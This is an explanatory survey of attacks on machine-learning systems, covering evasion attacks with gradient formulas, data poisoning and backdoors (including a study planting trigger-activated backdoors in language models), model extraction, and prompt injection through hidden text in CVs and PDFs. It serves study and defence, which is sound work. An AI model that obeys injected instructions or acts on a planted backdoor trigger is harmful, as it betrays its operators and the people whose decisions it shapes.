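# Attacks on AI decision-making in transport and the courts

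## What does it mean to hack a system that learns?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on computer systems that learn from data, and of ways to withstand them. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) behind most programs that recognise images, transcribe speech or write text. Cars use it to interpret the road, police forces use it to match faces, and lawyers and some courts use it to work through documents. A conventional hacker looks for a mistake in a system, such as a bug in its code or a careless password. Systems that learn have these weaknesses too, but an outsider can also make them decide wrongly by changing the examples they learn from or the scene in front of their cameras, even when all the code runs as intended.

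### From data to action

A system that learns is built around a model, a program whose behaviour depends on numbers fitted to data instead of on hand-written rules. A model can have anywhere from a few of these numbers, called parameters, to hundreds of billions, according to *Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020), a Georgetown University primer for policymakers. In a neural network, the kind of model behind most image recognition, the parameters set the strength of the connections between many small units of calculation.

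Training finds good values for the parameters. Herpig (2019), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the Berlin think tank now called interface, describes how this works for a model that recognises stop signs. A company takes photographs of traffic signs or buys them from a supplier. Workers label each picture "stop sign" or "no stop sign". A training program then adjusts the parameters until the model's answers match the labels as closely as possible. This procedure does not separate the patterns the company wants from those it does not want, such as a human prejudice in the data. The finished model also has no understanding of what a sign is for. Comiter (2019) observed in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* that even a model that recognises stop signs almost perfectly has only patterns that go with a label.

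The company then installs the model in a car. Some models keep learning in use, while others don't change after training. On the road, a camera turns the view into a digital image and the model classifies it. If the model detects a stop sign, the system sends a signal to the brakes. A speed sensor measures how the car is slowing, and the system adjusts the braking until the car stops where it should. Herpig's example is deliberately simple. In a real vehicle, one model may analyse video and another the readings from laser or radar, a third may combine the results into a decision, and a human driver may be able to overrule it.

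### Three routes to a wrong decision

An attacker can interfere at nearly every point in that chain, including the photographs, the labels, the model, the sensors, the brakes and the metal sign at the junction. Defence depends on how the attacker reaches each point.

The oldest route is ordinary intrusion. A finished model is a file on a computer, and a hacker who breaks into that computer can alter or replace the file. An intruder can also leave the model alone and tamper with the systems around it. In one of Herpig's examples, the attacker makes a brake that no longer works report that the car is slowing down. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), leaves attacks on the underlying computer platforms to conventional cybersecurity. It uses the term "adversarial machine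 learning" for attacks that exploit the way a system learns from data.

Data poisoning means tampering with the data from which a model learns. Comiter gives the toy example of a face-recognition lock that should admit Alice and refuse Bob. If an attacker replaces some of the pictures labelled "Alice" with pictures of Bob, training runs without errors but produces a lock that opens for Bob. The attacker may have to hack into the system that stores the pictures, but often this is unnecessary, because many datasets come from public sources and hold millions of items, too many to check by hand. Lohn describes a way to poison a learning antivirus program from outside. The attacker first releases a harmless program that resembles the planned malware, waits until the antivirus model has learned that such code is safe, and then releases the malware.

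Poisoned data can also plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the model's output when a chosen trigger appears. The attacker must influence the training data and later present the trigger to the finished model. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only type in the literature that requires both. Backdoors are also hard to remove. Retraining is the usual way to update a model, but as Herpig noted, retraining on the same poisoned data preserves the flaw.

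In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input to a trained model so that the model makes a wrong decision. This requires no break-in and no access to the training data. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and people often cannot see anything odd about it. Lohn made one from a photograph of Healy Hall, a towered building at Georgetown. A common image-recognition model labelled the original a castle with 85.8 percent confidence. Lohn then made many small changes to the pixels, each calculated to push the model toward the desired answer. The picture looked the same to a person, but the model labelled it a triceratops with 99.9 percent confidence. The attack took no more than 20 lines of code and ran in about a second.

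Having an exact copy of the model allowed Lohn to choose the dinosaur. An attacker without a copy could still expect the doctored picture to fool many other image classifiers, but would find it harder to choose which wrong answer they gave. The routes are therefore often combined in practice. A thief who steals a model file by ordinary hacking can use it to design adversarial examples. The final step may then require no computer, only a few pieces of tape on a sign in a public street, where the car's maker has no control and would get no alert.

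### What the attacker wants, knows and can touch

Computer security classifies harm by which of three properties a system loses: confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality fails when information leaks. For example, an attacker may work out whether a particular patient's records were in a medical model's training data by asking the model many questions and checking how confident its answers are. Integrity fails when the system gives wrong results, as with the lock, the antivirus program and Healy Hall. Availability fails when the system slows down or stops. NIST's taxonomy uses the same three categories but calls confidentiality "privacy".

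For a car at a junction or a judge weighing evidence, integrity is usually the property at stake, because a wrong result can pass for a right one. But the categories of attack overlap, since an attacker can attack a system's integrity in order to put it out of service. Comiter describes an attack that makes a security camera raise the alarm at stray cats and moving branches until its exasperated operators switch it off.

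Whether an attack is plausible depends on what the attacker wants, knows and can reach. A threat model states these three things. For the stop sign, it might state that the attacker wants cars to run through one junction, knows roughly what kind of model they use, and can reach the sign but not the cars. If the attacker can also reach the supplier's photographs, the danger extends from one junction to every car with that model.

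Researchers classify attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model and its training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no such knowledge and may only be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box attacks fall in between. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical and treat white-box attacks as a worst-case test. An attack that succeeds in the laboratory may therefore depend on knowledge that few real attackers would have.

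The opposite error, assuming no attacker, was common for a long time. Herpig cites Nicolas Papernot and Ian Goodfellow, who wrote in 2016 that developers had mostly worked with "a very weak threat model, in which there is no opponent". That assumption may be adequate for a program that recommends films, which Lohn saw little incentive to attack, but it is a poor one for border control or criminal justice. Herpig counted both among the prime targets because so much depends on their decisions.

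### A misread sign is not yet a crash

Suppose an attack on the stop sign makes the car's vision model report a speed limit of 45 miles per hour. This is a component error, a wrong output from one model inside a larger system. A system failure is a harmful action or decision by the whole system, including the people in it, such as the car driving into the junction and hitting someone.

Lohn used this case to show how much can lie between a vision model's mistake and a crash. The car's laser or radar may detect crossing traffic. Its software may contain a rule against crossing a blind junction at speed, or a map-like expectation that junctions of this kind have stop signs. The system can also observe other cars stopping, and a human driver may notice that something is wrong. Any of these can stop the car even though the vision model is still mistaken. Even if they all fail, the attack causes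 damage only if there is something in the junction to hit.

Lohn acknowledged that such safeguards have limits. A determined attacker can try to deceive several sensors at once or look for a single part on which everything else depends, and a person who has stopped paying attention offers little protection. But a test in which a model misreads a photograph of a sign establishes only a component error, and someone has to follow that error through the rest of the car to establish a system failure.

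Comiter left out that step. The paper's introduction opens with a terrorist who needs only tape and walking shoes. Tape on one stop sign causes an accident, and tape at the largest junctions of big cities brings the transport system "to its knees". Comiter says the tape makes cars read the stop sign as a green light, while Lohn, citing the same experiment by Kevin Eykholt and colleagues, says they read it as a speed limit sign. The scenario requires cars that obey a single camera reading and have no other reason to stop.

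### The warnings of 2019 and 2020

Comiter, Herpig and Lohn all wrote for policymakers when researchers knew these attacks well but governments paid little attention to them. They relied on laboratory experiments and a few demonstrations outside the laboratory. In 2019, for example, the Chinese technology company Tencent released a video in which a small sticker on the road made a Tesla veer while it was driving itself. Their predictions are now several years old and can be checked.

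Writing at Harvard's Belfer Center in August 2019, Comiter argued that the "AI attack" was a new kind of cyberattack, both because the weakness lies in the learning method itself, leaving no programmer's error to correct, and because physical objects such as tape could now be used as weapons against computers. He named five areas as the most exposed: content filters on social networks, the military, law enforcement, human tasks that AI was taking over (including driving), and civil society, where dissidents might use the same methods against state surveillance. He predicted that criminals would attack police AI systems as these spread, and that easy tools would let everyone from hostile states to lone individuals carry out such attacks.

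That last prediction was based on an analogy with deepfakes, the synthetic videos that amateurs began to make in large numbers once an app let them apply a difficult technique with a click. Comiter thought that making attacks on AI just as easy would be "a weekend project". The analogy fits making an attack better than using one. The maker of a fake video can judge on their own screen whether it looks convincing, whereas a doctored sign has to work on a passing car that its maker may never have examined. Lohn also thought the attacks easy to create, but acknowledged that the difficulty of delivering them and causing the intended harm would vary from case to case.

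Two months after Comiter, Herpig considered how far the damage might spread. Herpig expected AI to move into critical infrastructure, courts, surveillance and the military, often as several models that rely on one another's results. An attacker who compromised one model could then cause wrong decisions in all the models downstream, unless a safeguard such as human approval stopped the errors from spreading. Herpig wrote that more automation and larger networks would make "potentially catastrophic chain reactions" more likely. Investigators would also struggle, since it might be impossible to prove who had put patches on a street to misdirect passing cars. A second paper added that there would be "capable and willing threat actors" and called for fail-safes.

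The first study is more cautious in its details than in its summary. It says that cars and similar systems normally have redundant safety features, which make complete failure "rather unlikely", and predicts that attacks on single parts will mainly weaken them. It presents courts as a high-stakes setting, but its two worked examples concern a stop sign and a computer network, and it describes no attack on a court.

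In December 2020, Lohn warned that a flaw in a model often can't be patched the way a software bug usually can, because it comes from the way the parameters fit the data. Lohn compared it to a hardware fault. If defenders trained a model to resist one kind of alteration, attackers could switch to a slightly different kind, and finding a new attack tended to cost less than retraining the model. NIST's 2025 taxonomy describes a similar situation, in which the widely used learning methods have no mathematical proof of security and most defences are used because they seem to work.

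Lohn drew two predictions from this. The first was that attacks on machine learning were "likely to become common", because they were easy to carry out, worked on every type of model and were hard to stop. The second was that defences inside the model would keep failing against skilled attackers for years, so protection would have to come from the system around it, through backup components and people able to step in. The first prediction assumes that attackers will use a weakness because it exists, as they often have with ordinary software. Even if Lohn was right about every technical point, that prediction could fail if the people with a reason to attack a car or a court find an easier way to get what they want.

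## How can an attacker make a trained model decide wrongly?

Many models decide by calculating a score and comparing it with a threshold. A filter for malicious files, for example, may block every file that scores above zero. To get a malicious file past the filter, an attacker must lower its score below zero without breaking the file. Spammers did something similar for years by trial and error, disguising suspicious words or padding their messages with innocent ones. Researchers then showed that an attacker could calculate the necessary changes using much the same mathematics that trains the model.

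### The attacker's optimisation problem

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper that first appeared in 2013, stated the attacker's task in general form. Let g(x) be the score that the model gives to an input x, with high scores meaning "malicious". The attacker starts from a malicious file x⁰ and looks for the version of it with the lowest score, without straying too far from the original:

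minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

The distance d stands for the effort the changes take or what the attacker loses by making them. A spammer, for instance, can replace only so many words before the message stops making sense. Biggio and colleagues had the attacker aim for the lowest possible score instead of one just below the threshold, because a defender could catch borderline cases by moving the threshold slightly.

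Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) independently studied attacks on image recognition in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They chose a wrong answer in advance and searched for the smallest change to a picture that would produce it. The search succeeded for every image they tried on every network they studied, and the altered pictures were hard to tell from the originals. The paper introduced the term "adversarial examples".

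A third version, from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, makes the connection with training explicit:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all changes δ in the set S

Here x is the input, δ the change to it, y the right answer and θ the model's parameters. The loss, L, measures how wrong the model's answer is. After training has adjusted θ to lower the loss, the attacker keeps θ fixed and changes the input to raise it. The set S contains the changes that the threat model permits. For images, researchers often let each pixel value change by at most a small amount, ε. This bound is easy to calculate with but only roughly matches what people notice. Mądry and colleagues left better measures of visual similarity to future research.

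### Why small changes add up

A linear classifier, a simple kind of model, shows why an attack can succeed even when the attacker can change each input only slightly. The classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose it has 1,000 inputs, and its weights, some positive and some negative, have an average size of 0.1. It gives a file a score of +0.6, which means "malicious", and the attacker may change each input by at most 0.01.

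The best attack is to lower every input that has a positive weight by 0.01 and raise every input that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change reduces the score by only 0.001 on average, but there are 1,000 of them, so together they reduce it by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.0. The score falls from +0.6 to −0.4, and the model classifies the file as harmless.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave the general rule in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). If a model has n inputs with weights of average size m, and an attacker can change each input by at most ε, the attacker can shift the score by up to ε × m × n. For the same limit on each change, the largest possible shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs. With ten inputs, the attack above would have moved the score by 0.01. A small colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs.

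The direction of the changes matters as much as their number. If the attacker had randomly raised or lowered each input, most of the changes would have cancelled out, and the score would typically have moved by only about 0.03. Szegedy and colleagues saw this difference when they tested a model on handwritten digits. With random noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable, the model still classified about half of them correctly, but calculated changes about one-sixteenth as large made it misclassify them all. A system can therefore do well in tests with rain, dirt or a poor camera and still be easy to attack, since accidental disturbances almost never push the inputs in the directions set by the model's weights.

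### One step or many

A linear function often approximates a neural network well when the network's inputs change only slightly. The approximation comes from the gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises as each input rises. Training uses a similar calculation for the parameters, so developers already have software that computes gradients.

Goodfellow and colleagues used the gradient for an attack in a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

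x + ε × sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The symbol ∇ₓL stands for the gradient, and "sign" keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative. Each pixel value therefore moves by the full permitted amount in whichever direction raises the loss. For a linear classifier with two classes, this is exactly the best attack within the bound. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and the attack raised its error rate from 1.6 percent to 99 percent. A neural network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4 percent of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent in its wrong answers.

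These digit experiments allowed changes of up to a quarter of the range from black to white. People can see changes this large but can still read the digits. Photographs have many more input values and need smaller changes. Goodfellow and colleagues changed a well-known image-recognition network's answer by altering each pixel value by 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

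A single long step can miss, because the gradient changes along the way. The repeated form of the attack, projected gradient descent, takes many short steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α × sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

Here t is the step number and α is the length of each step. Π stands for projection, which means that if a step leads outside the permitted set, the attack returns to the nearest permitted point and continues from there.

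This search could get stuck at a mediocre solution and miss a much better one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by starting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several small images. The searches ended at many different altered images, but the final loss for each original was nearly always about the same. This suggests that the attacker's starting point matters little. They also conjectured that no other attack based on gradients alone would do much better, though they could not rule out rare exceptions.

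Lohn used projected gradient descent to alter the picture of Healy Hall and fool MobileNetV2, a small, widely available network. To get a particular wrong answer, an attacker changes the image along the gradient that raises the model's confidence in that answer. MobileNetV2 classified the original picture as a castle with 85.8 percent confidence and the altered one as a triceratops with 99.9 percent, so sending uncertain cases to a human reviewer would not have helped here.

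### Attacking a model from the outside

All of these calculations require the model's gradient and therefore white-box access. An attacker with black-box access has to estimate the gradient or do without it.

If the model reports its confidence, the attacker can estimate the gradient by making many small changes to an input and measuring how the confidence changes. If it gives only a final answer, the attacker can start from an input that the model already gets wrong and move it step by step towards the input they want misclassified, rejecting any step that makes the answer correct. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods usually need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can readily send that many to an online service that answers anyone who pays, but that is much harder when the model is inside a product that never shows its outputs, or when an operator would notice a thousand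 nearly identical requests.

The alternative is a transfer attack, in which the attacker trains a substitute model for the same task, creates adversarial examples for it with full white-box access, and then tries them on the real target. Biggio and colleagues already included this case in their threat model, with an attacker who knew the type of model and how it represented files but had neither the model nor its training data. The attacker collected similar files from another source and, where possible, labelled them with the target's answers so that the substitute would imitate the target more closely.

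How often adversarial examples made for one model also fool another varies widely. Szegedy and colleagues created examples for six models that read handwritten digits and tried each set on the other five. The success rates ranged from 2 percent to 87 percent, with the highest between two linear classifiers that differed only in one training setting. Examples made for one neural network fooled a somewhat larger one 6.6 percent of the time, while examples made for the larger network fooled the smaller one 20.3 percent of the time. These figures probably understate what an attacker could achieve, because the changes were close to the smallest that worked on the original model. Goodfellow and colleagues allowed larger changes and got much higher rates. They trained twelve networks of the same design from different random starting points and combined their answers. Examples aimed at one of the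 twelve made the combined answer wrong 87.9 percent of the time, compared with 91.1 percent for examples aimed at all twelve.

The two groups also disagreed about why transfer happens. Szegedy and colleagues thought adversarial examples lay in small "pockets" that random sampling would rarely hit, which makes it strange that two separately trained models would have pockets in the same places. Goodfellow and colleagues followed the gradient away from a correctly classified image and found a long, unbroken stretch of wrong answers. They concluded that the direction of a change matters more than the exact point it reaches. Models trained for the same task tend to learn similar weights, so a direction that causes errors in one will often cause errors in another.

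If this account is right, two models should also often make the same mistake. Goodfellow and colleagues found that when altered digits fooled both a deep network and a simple linear classifier, the two agreed on the wrong digit 84.6 percent of the time. For a strongly non-linear model, the agreement was 54.3 percent. Linearity therefore seems to explain much of the transfer, though Goodfellow's team acknowledged that it did not explain all of it. Vassilev and colleagues mention a later explanation, that models rely on patterns in images that do not correspond to anything people perceive. The two explanations are compatible, since models trained on similar data could pick up the same patterns.

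Because an attack built on one model can transfer to another, keeping a model secret protects it less than it seems to. But the attacker can't be sure the attack will transfer. A success rate of 20 percent may be acceptable to an attacker who can try repeatedly, though not to one who has a single chance at an unknown model.

### When the change has to survive the real world

An attacker in the street can alter only an object and cannot set the value of every pixel, as an attacker on a computer can. A camera photographs the object from changing distances and angles, in changing light, so a faint pattern calculated for one photograph is likely to blur or shift until it no longer lines up with the model's weights.

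To make an attack work when the view of an object varies, the attacker usually looks for a single change that raises the model's average loss over many simulated views, instead of its loss on one image. The simulated views differ in viewpoint, size and brightness. Researchers call this method expectation over transformation. The change has to work in all these views, so it is generally larger and coarser than one made to attack a single file. People can usually see it, so the attacker has to make it look harmless instead of invisible.

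Vassilev and colleagues describe several attacks on trained models. Mahmood Sharif and colleagues printed spectacle frames that made face-recognition systems miss the wearer or mistake them for someone else. Eykholt and colleagues designed the black and white stickers in their road-sign experiment to work under varying conditions. Object detectors, which first have to find the objects in a scene, are harder to attack than classifiers that receive a single cropped picture. A detector examines many overlapping regions at different scales, and the attack has to succeed in several of them.

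Attacks on computer files are constrained too, because an attacker who changes the numbers a model reads must still produce a file that works. Removing content from a PDF is not feasible, so Biggio and colleagues allowed their attacker only to add content, which was still enough to evade the detectors. According to the later survey *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), fewer than ten added keywords could get a malicious PDF past a linear detector.

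Real attackers have mostly used cruder methods. In the second half of 2020, the identity-verification company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the identity checks that US states used for unemployment benefits. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of other people. Vassilev and colleagues count these as evasion attacks, but a good mask might also fool a human clerk, so these attempts are little evidence of weaknesses specific to machine learning.

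In a second case, closer to the subject of the research, Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues studied 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, and identified 100 of them as adversarial. The makers of those pages had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none appeared to have used optimisation. But the sample left out pages that the detector had classified with confidence, and a successful gradient attack, like the one on Healy Hall, can make a model give a wrong answer with high confidence. Such pages would have passed without review. The study is therefore good evidence that simple tricks are common, but weaker evidence that attackers don't use sophisticated ones.

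### Poisoning: general damage and hidden triggers

In an evasion attack, the attacker looks for weaknesses that training left by accident, while data poisoning creates new ones. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish attacks that make a model worse at everything from attacks that change its answers only in chosen cases.

The older kind of attack makes a model less accurate in general. In 2008 Blaine Nelson and colleagues showed how to ruin a spam filter by sending it spam containing long runs of words from ordinary correspondence. The filter learned to associate these words with spam and began to block legitimate mail. Another simple method is to mislabel training examples, but this can require a large share of the data. The operator is also likely to notice, because the model's accuracy falls in routine tests.

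An attacker who wants one particular wrong decision needs a less conspicuous attack. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer for a few chosen inputs and leaves its other answers unchanged. A backdoor goes further and changes the answer for any input to which the attacker adds a trigger. Tianyu Gu and colleagues demonstrated the first backdoor in 2017 by putting a small patch on some of the training images and changing the labels of those images to the answer they wanted. The trained classifier then gave that answer for any image with the patch.

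The linear classifier from the earlier example can learn such a rule if it has one more input, which is 1 if a file contains the trigger and 0 if it does not. During training, each example adjusts a weight in proportion to the corresponding input. Clean files have a 0 there, so they leave the new weight unchanged. Each poisoned file has a 1 and the label "harmless", so it pushes the weight down. If the weight reaches −2, adding the trigger lowers a score of +0.6 to −1.4. Files without the trigger get the same scores as before, so tests on clean data don't reveal the rule.

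In a neural network the trigger has no input of its own, so the network has to learn to detect it, using parameters that also serve other purposes. The principle is similar, though. A pattern that always comes with the same label is easy to learn, and the network learns that a certain mark means "harmless" the same way it learns any other pattern. Alaa Khaddaj and colleagues showed that, without further assumptions about the attack, nothing distinguishes a backdoor from a genuine pattern in the data.

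Triggers can be everyday objects. Emily Wenger and colleagues used sunglasses and earrings to set off backdoors in face-recognition models. When someone else labels the data, an attacker can use a "clean-label" attack, in which the poisoned examples are labelled correctly but contain subtle alterations that mislead the model. Such attacks usually need more examples. Many companies build on models from outside suppliers, so an attacker can also tamper with a model directly and offer it to others. In some experiments, a backdoor planted this way survived further training by the next developer.

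Poisoning requires some influence over training, which makes it difficult outside the laboratory. The real cases that Vassilev and colleagues list all involve systems that kept learning after their release, so attackers could reach the training data by using the product. In 2016 Twitter users took less than 24 hours to corrupt Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to try to mislead Gmail's filter. Someone also submitted many variants of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a shared malware-scanning service, causing it to misclassify that family.

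### The 250-document study

Attackers can also target large language models, the systems behind chatbots, through the text used to train them. The first and longest stage of training, called pretraining, uses enormous amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of this text, such as 0.1 percent. On that assumption, the attack would become harder as models grew, and eventually impractical, because larger models train on more text.

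In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions reported that this assumption was wrong for the attacks they tested (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, each on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. To separate the effect of the amount of data from that of model size, they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text. They trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

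The researchers trained the models to produce random text when a trigger phrase appeared and to write normally otherwise. They chose this behaviour partly because it is easy to measure during pretraining, by comparing how disordered the output is with and without the trigger. One hundred poisoned documents were not enough for any model, but 250 reliably worked for all four sizes. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of its training text.

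The linear example offers a partial intuition, because no amount of clean data reduces the trigger's weight there. Souly and colleagues also suggest that more clean text may dilute the poison, but larger models learn more from each example, so the two effects may roughly offset each other. The intuition has a limit, though. In a separate test, the team planted a backdoor that made a partly trained model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it.

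That test confirmed that the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. Experiments with fine-tuning, the later and smaller stage of training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, confirmed it too. The planted behaviour in those experiments was more serious, because the models complied with harmful requests when the trigger was present and refused them otherwise. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

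The study undermines the belief that sheer volume of data protects large models, but it does not demonstrate a complete attack. The team did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later stages that a commercial model goes through, and earlier research on this is inconclusive. The largest model tested had thirteen billion parameters, well short of the hundreds of billions that the biggest models had by 2020. The backdoor made models produce gibberish, which is easy to notice. One that made a model favour one side in a dispute, or write subtly unsafe code, would be far more useful to an attacker but may take more documents to plant. Anthropic noted in its account of the study that earlier work had found such complex behaviours harder to plant than gibberish.

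Anthropic also argued that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen page into the training data at all, rather than the number of documents needed. This is not always difficult. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Nicholas Carlini and others that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of the text of Wikipedia, which is far more than 250 documents.

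### Copying the model first

Model extraction means reconstructing a model from its outputs. NIST's taxonomy lists it among the privacy attacks because it leaks the owner's confidential property. It also matters for integrity because the attacker can calculate gradients on the copy.

An attacker can extract the linear classifier with 1,000 inputs by using school algebra to solve for its 1,000 weights and one constant. If the model returns its exact score, each query gives one equation, so 1,001 well-chosen queries are enough. If it returns only "malicious" or "harmless", the attacker has to search for inputs on the boundary between the two, which takes more queries.

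Florian Tramèr and colleagues carried out the first such attacks on several commercial online services, copying both simple statistical models and neural networks. Large networks are much harder to copy. Matthew Jagielski and colleagues showed that an exact copy is impossible in general, and that even a copy with identical behaviour can take an infeasible amount of computation. Other attackers instead measure the electromagnetic signals that a chip emits while it runs the model, but they need to get close to the hardware.

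An attacker who wants to cause wrong decisions rarely needs an exact copy of the model, because a rough imitation can serve as the substitute model in a transfer attack. Researchers trained an imitation of the security company Proofpoint's email-protection system and used what they learned to get past the real one. Limiting the number of queries slows this down, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that a determined attacker with enough resources can get around the limits.

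### From spam filters to language models

Research on these attacks began well before adversarial images became famous. Michael Kearns and Ming Li published a theoretical analysis of learning from maliciously corrupted data in 1988, and in 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues described how to evade linear spam filters. In 2013, Biggio, Szegedy and their colleagues added a method that also worked on non-linear models, including the neural networks that were then transforming image recognition. Goodfellow and colleagues published a fast version a year later, and Mądry and colleagues turned repeated use of that version into a standard test of a model's resistance to attack.

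The basic calculation has changed little since, but researchers have extended it from images to other material and reduced how much access to the model an attacker needs. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, for example, made a speech-recognition program transcribe recordings as any sentence they chose, using changes so slight that the recordings sounded almost the same. Written text has proved harder to attack because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount, and replacing it may change the meaning for human readers too.

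The larger change is that Vassilev and colleagues now treat generative models, which produce text or images, separately from predictive ones, which classify or forecast. Poisoning and extraction apply to both. For generative models, they add misuse as an attacker's goal, which means getting a model to produce what its developer has forbidden. They also add prompt injection, in which the attacker can write the altered input in plain language without needing a gradient.

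## How can hidden text take control of a language model?

Prompt injection means placing text in material that a language model reads so that the model obeys it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 blog post by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs. One applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to disregard its instructions and approve the candidate, and the model may obey that sentence instead of assessing it as part of the CV.

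### One stream of text

A language model works on a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the recruitment system, the operator writes the instructions, including the requirements for the job. For each applicant, a program adds the text of the CV and passes the whole sequence to the model. The model calculates which tokens are likely to come next, appends one and repeats this until the answer is complete. Every token, including those from the CV, can influence the answer.

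Developers can put markers around the different parts of the input and train the model to give the operator's instructions priority. This makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the CV, but no separate mechanism prevents it from doing so. The model can't skip the CV, because it has to process the text to assess it.

Ordinary software has had a similar problem. Many websites keep their data in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. If a website builds each command by pasting in whatever a visitor types into a form, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change the command and perhaps read the whole database. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command apart from the visitor's text so that the database treats the text as a value, whatever it contains.

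David C warned that many security specialists expect a similar cure for prompt injection. But no such barrier can be built into a language model, because it only ever predicts the next token and does not distinguish instructions from data. David C therefore thought prompt injection might never be fully preventable, and called the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with special privileges that is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but the operator of a language model can only make the trick less likely to work or less harmful.

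Prompt injection is also less predictable than SQL injection. An SQL injection that works once will normally work every time on the same website, but an injected sentence may work on one model and not another, or only on some attempts. Researchers therefore report success rates.

### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker uses the system and types the text in. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the text into material that the system later processes for someone else, such as a CV, an email, a web page or a court filing. A camera can also pick up the text from a road sign. The indirect attacker doesn't need access to the system, and its user may not know that an attack is happening.

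### The page and the text layer

Many documents reach a model as PDF files. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, explain why a person and a model can get different text from the same file. A PDF contains commands for drawing characters at given positions, in a given font, size and colour. A viewer carries out these commands to display the page. Software that extracts the text collects the characters but often ignores how they would look. Text that is white on a white background, too small to see or beyond the edge of the page can therefore be invisible to a person but still be extracted as ordinary text.

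Even without hidden text, a PDF page can display one sentence while software extracts another. The part of a font that draws each character is separate from the table software uses to identify that character for copying and searching, and the PDF standard does not require the two to agree. This separation predates language models and has legitimate uses, such as search and accessibility.

Software can also turn each page into an image and read the text from that, which leaves out white text on a white background. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, tested several tools with white and tiny text. ChatGPT picked up both, as did Mistral OCR when it worked from the PDF. Mistral OCR missed both when it worked from an image, and so did Google's Gemini web chat. However, reading from an image only removes text that people can't see, so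 a visible instruction still gets through.

Liu and Ming built 25 types of PDF in which the extracted text could differ from what the page showed, and submitted them to seven commercial services. Depending on the service, 12 to 21 of these types led the model at least once in ten tries to report something that was not on the page. This never happened in 1,260 control runs without the mismatch. The planted text consisted of false statements and altered answers, so the study measured whether such text reaches the model and ends up in its answer, but not whether the model would obey a command.

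The software between the user and the model affected vulnerability more than the model itself did. Three Anthropic models of different ability were vulnerable to the same 15 of the 25 attack types. Gemini 3 was vulnerable to 12 when programs accessed it directly, but to none in its web chat with documents of up to 80 pages. At 120 pages, 21 types worked in the web chat, probably because the service had switched from page images to extracted text. Users got no sign of the change, and legal files are often longer than 120 pages.

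A failed attack can therefore mean that the model resisted the hidden text or that the text never reached it. In *Too Easily Fooled?*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025) put an instruction to give a particular answer above simple sums in a PDF. When the instruction was in white text, it consistently misled GPT-4o but had no effect on DeepSeek-V3. The same instruction often misled DeepSeek-V3 when it was in black text, which suggests that the white text had not reached that model. The white text may also not have reached DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering, which did not follow the white text but did follow the black text on multiple-choice questions.

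### Success against models that grade and compare

Prompt injection is easy to measure in grading tasks because researchers can count the changed scores. They call a model that grades or compares texts an "LLM-as-a-judge", although most of this research is not about courts. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies of such models, including several on prompt injection.

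In one of these, Maloyan and Namiot attacked five models on four tasks, including code review and predicting which answer people would prefer. Their most successful attack repeatedly altered the injected text and kept the versions that worked best. It succeeded 73.8 percent of the time against Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, a small open model from Google. Success rates averaged 50 to 68 percent for the open models and 27 to 44 percent for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which were older but much more capable. Attacks on the evaluator's own instructions, which an outsider normally can't reach, had success rates 15 percentage points higher on average than attacks placed in the text under evaluation.

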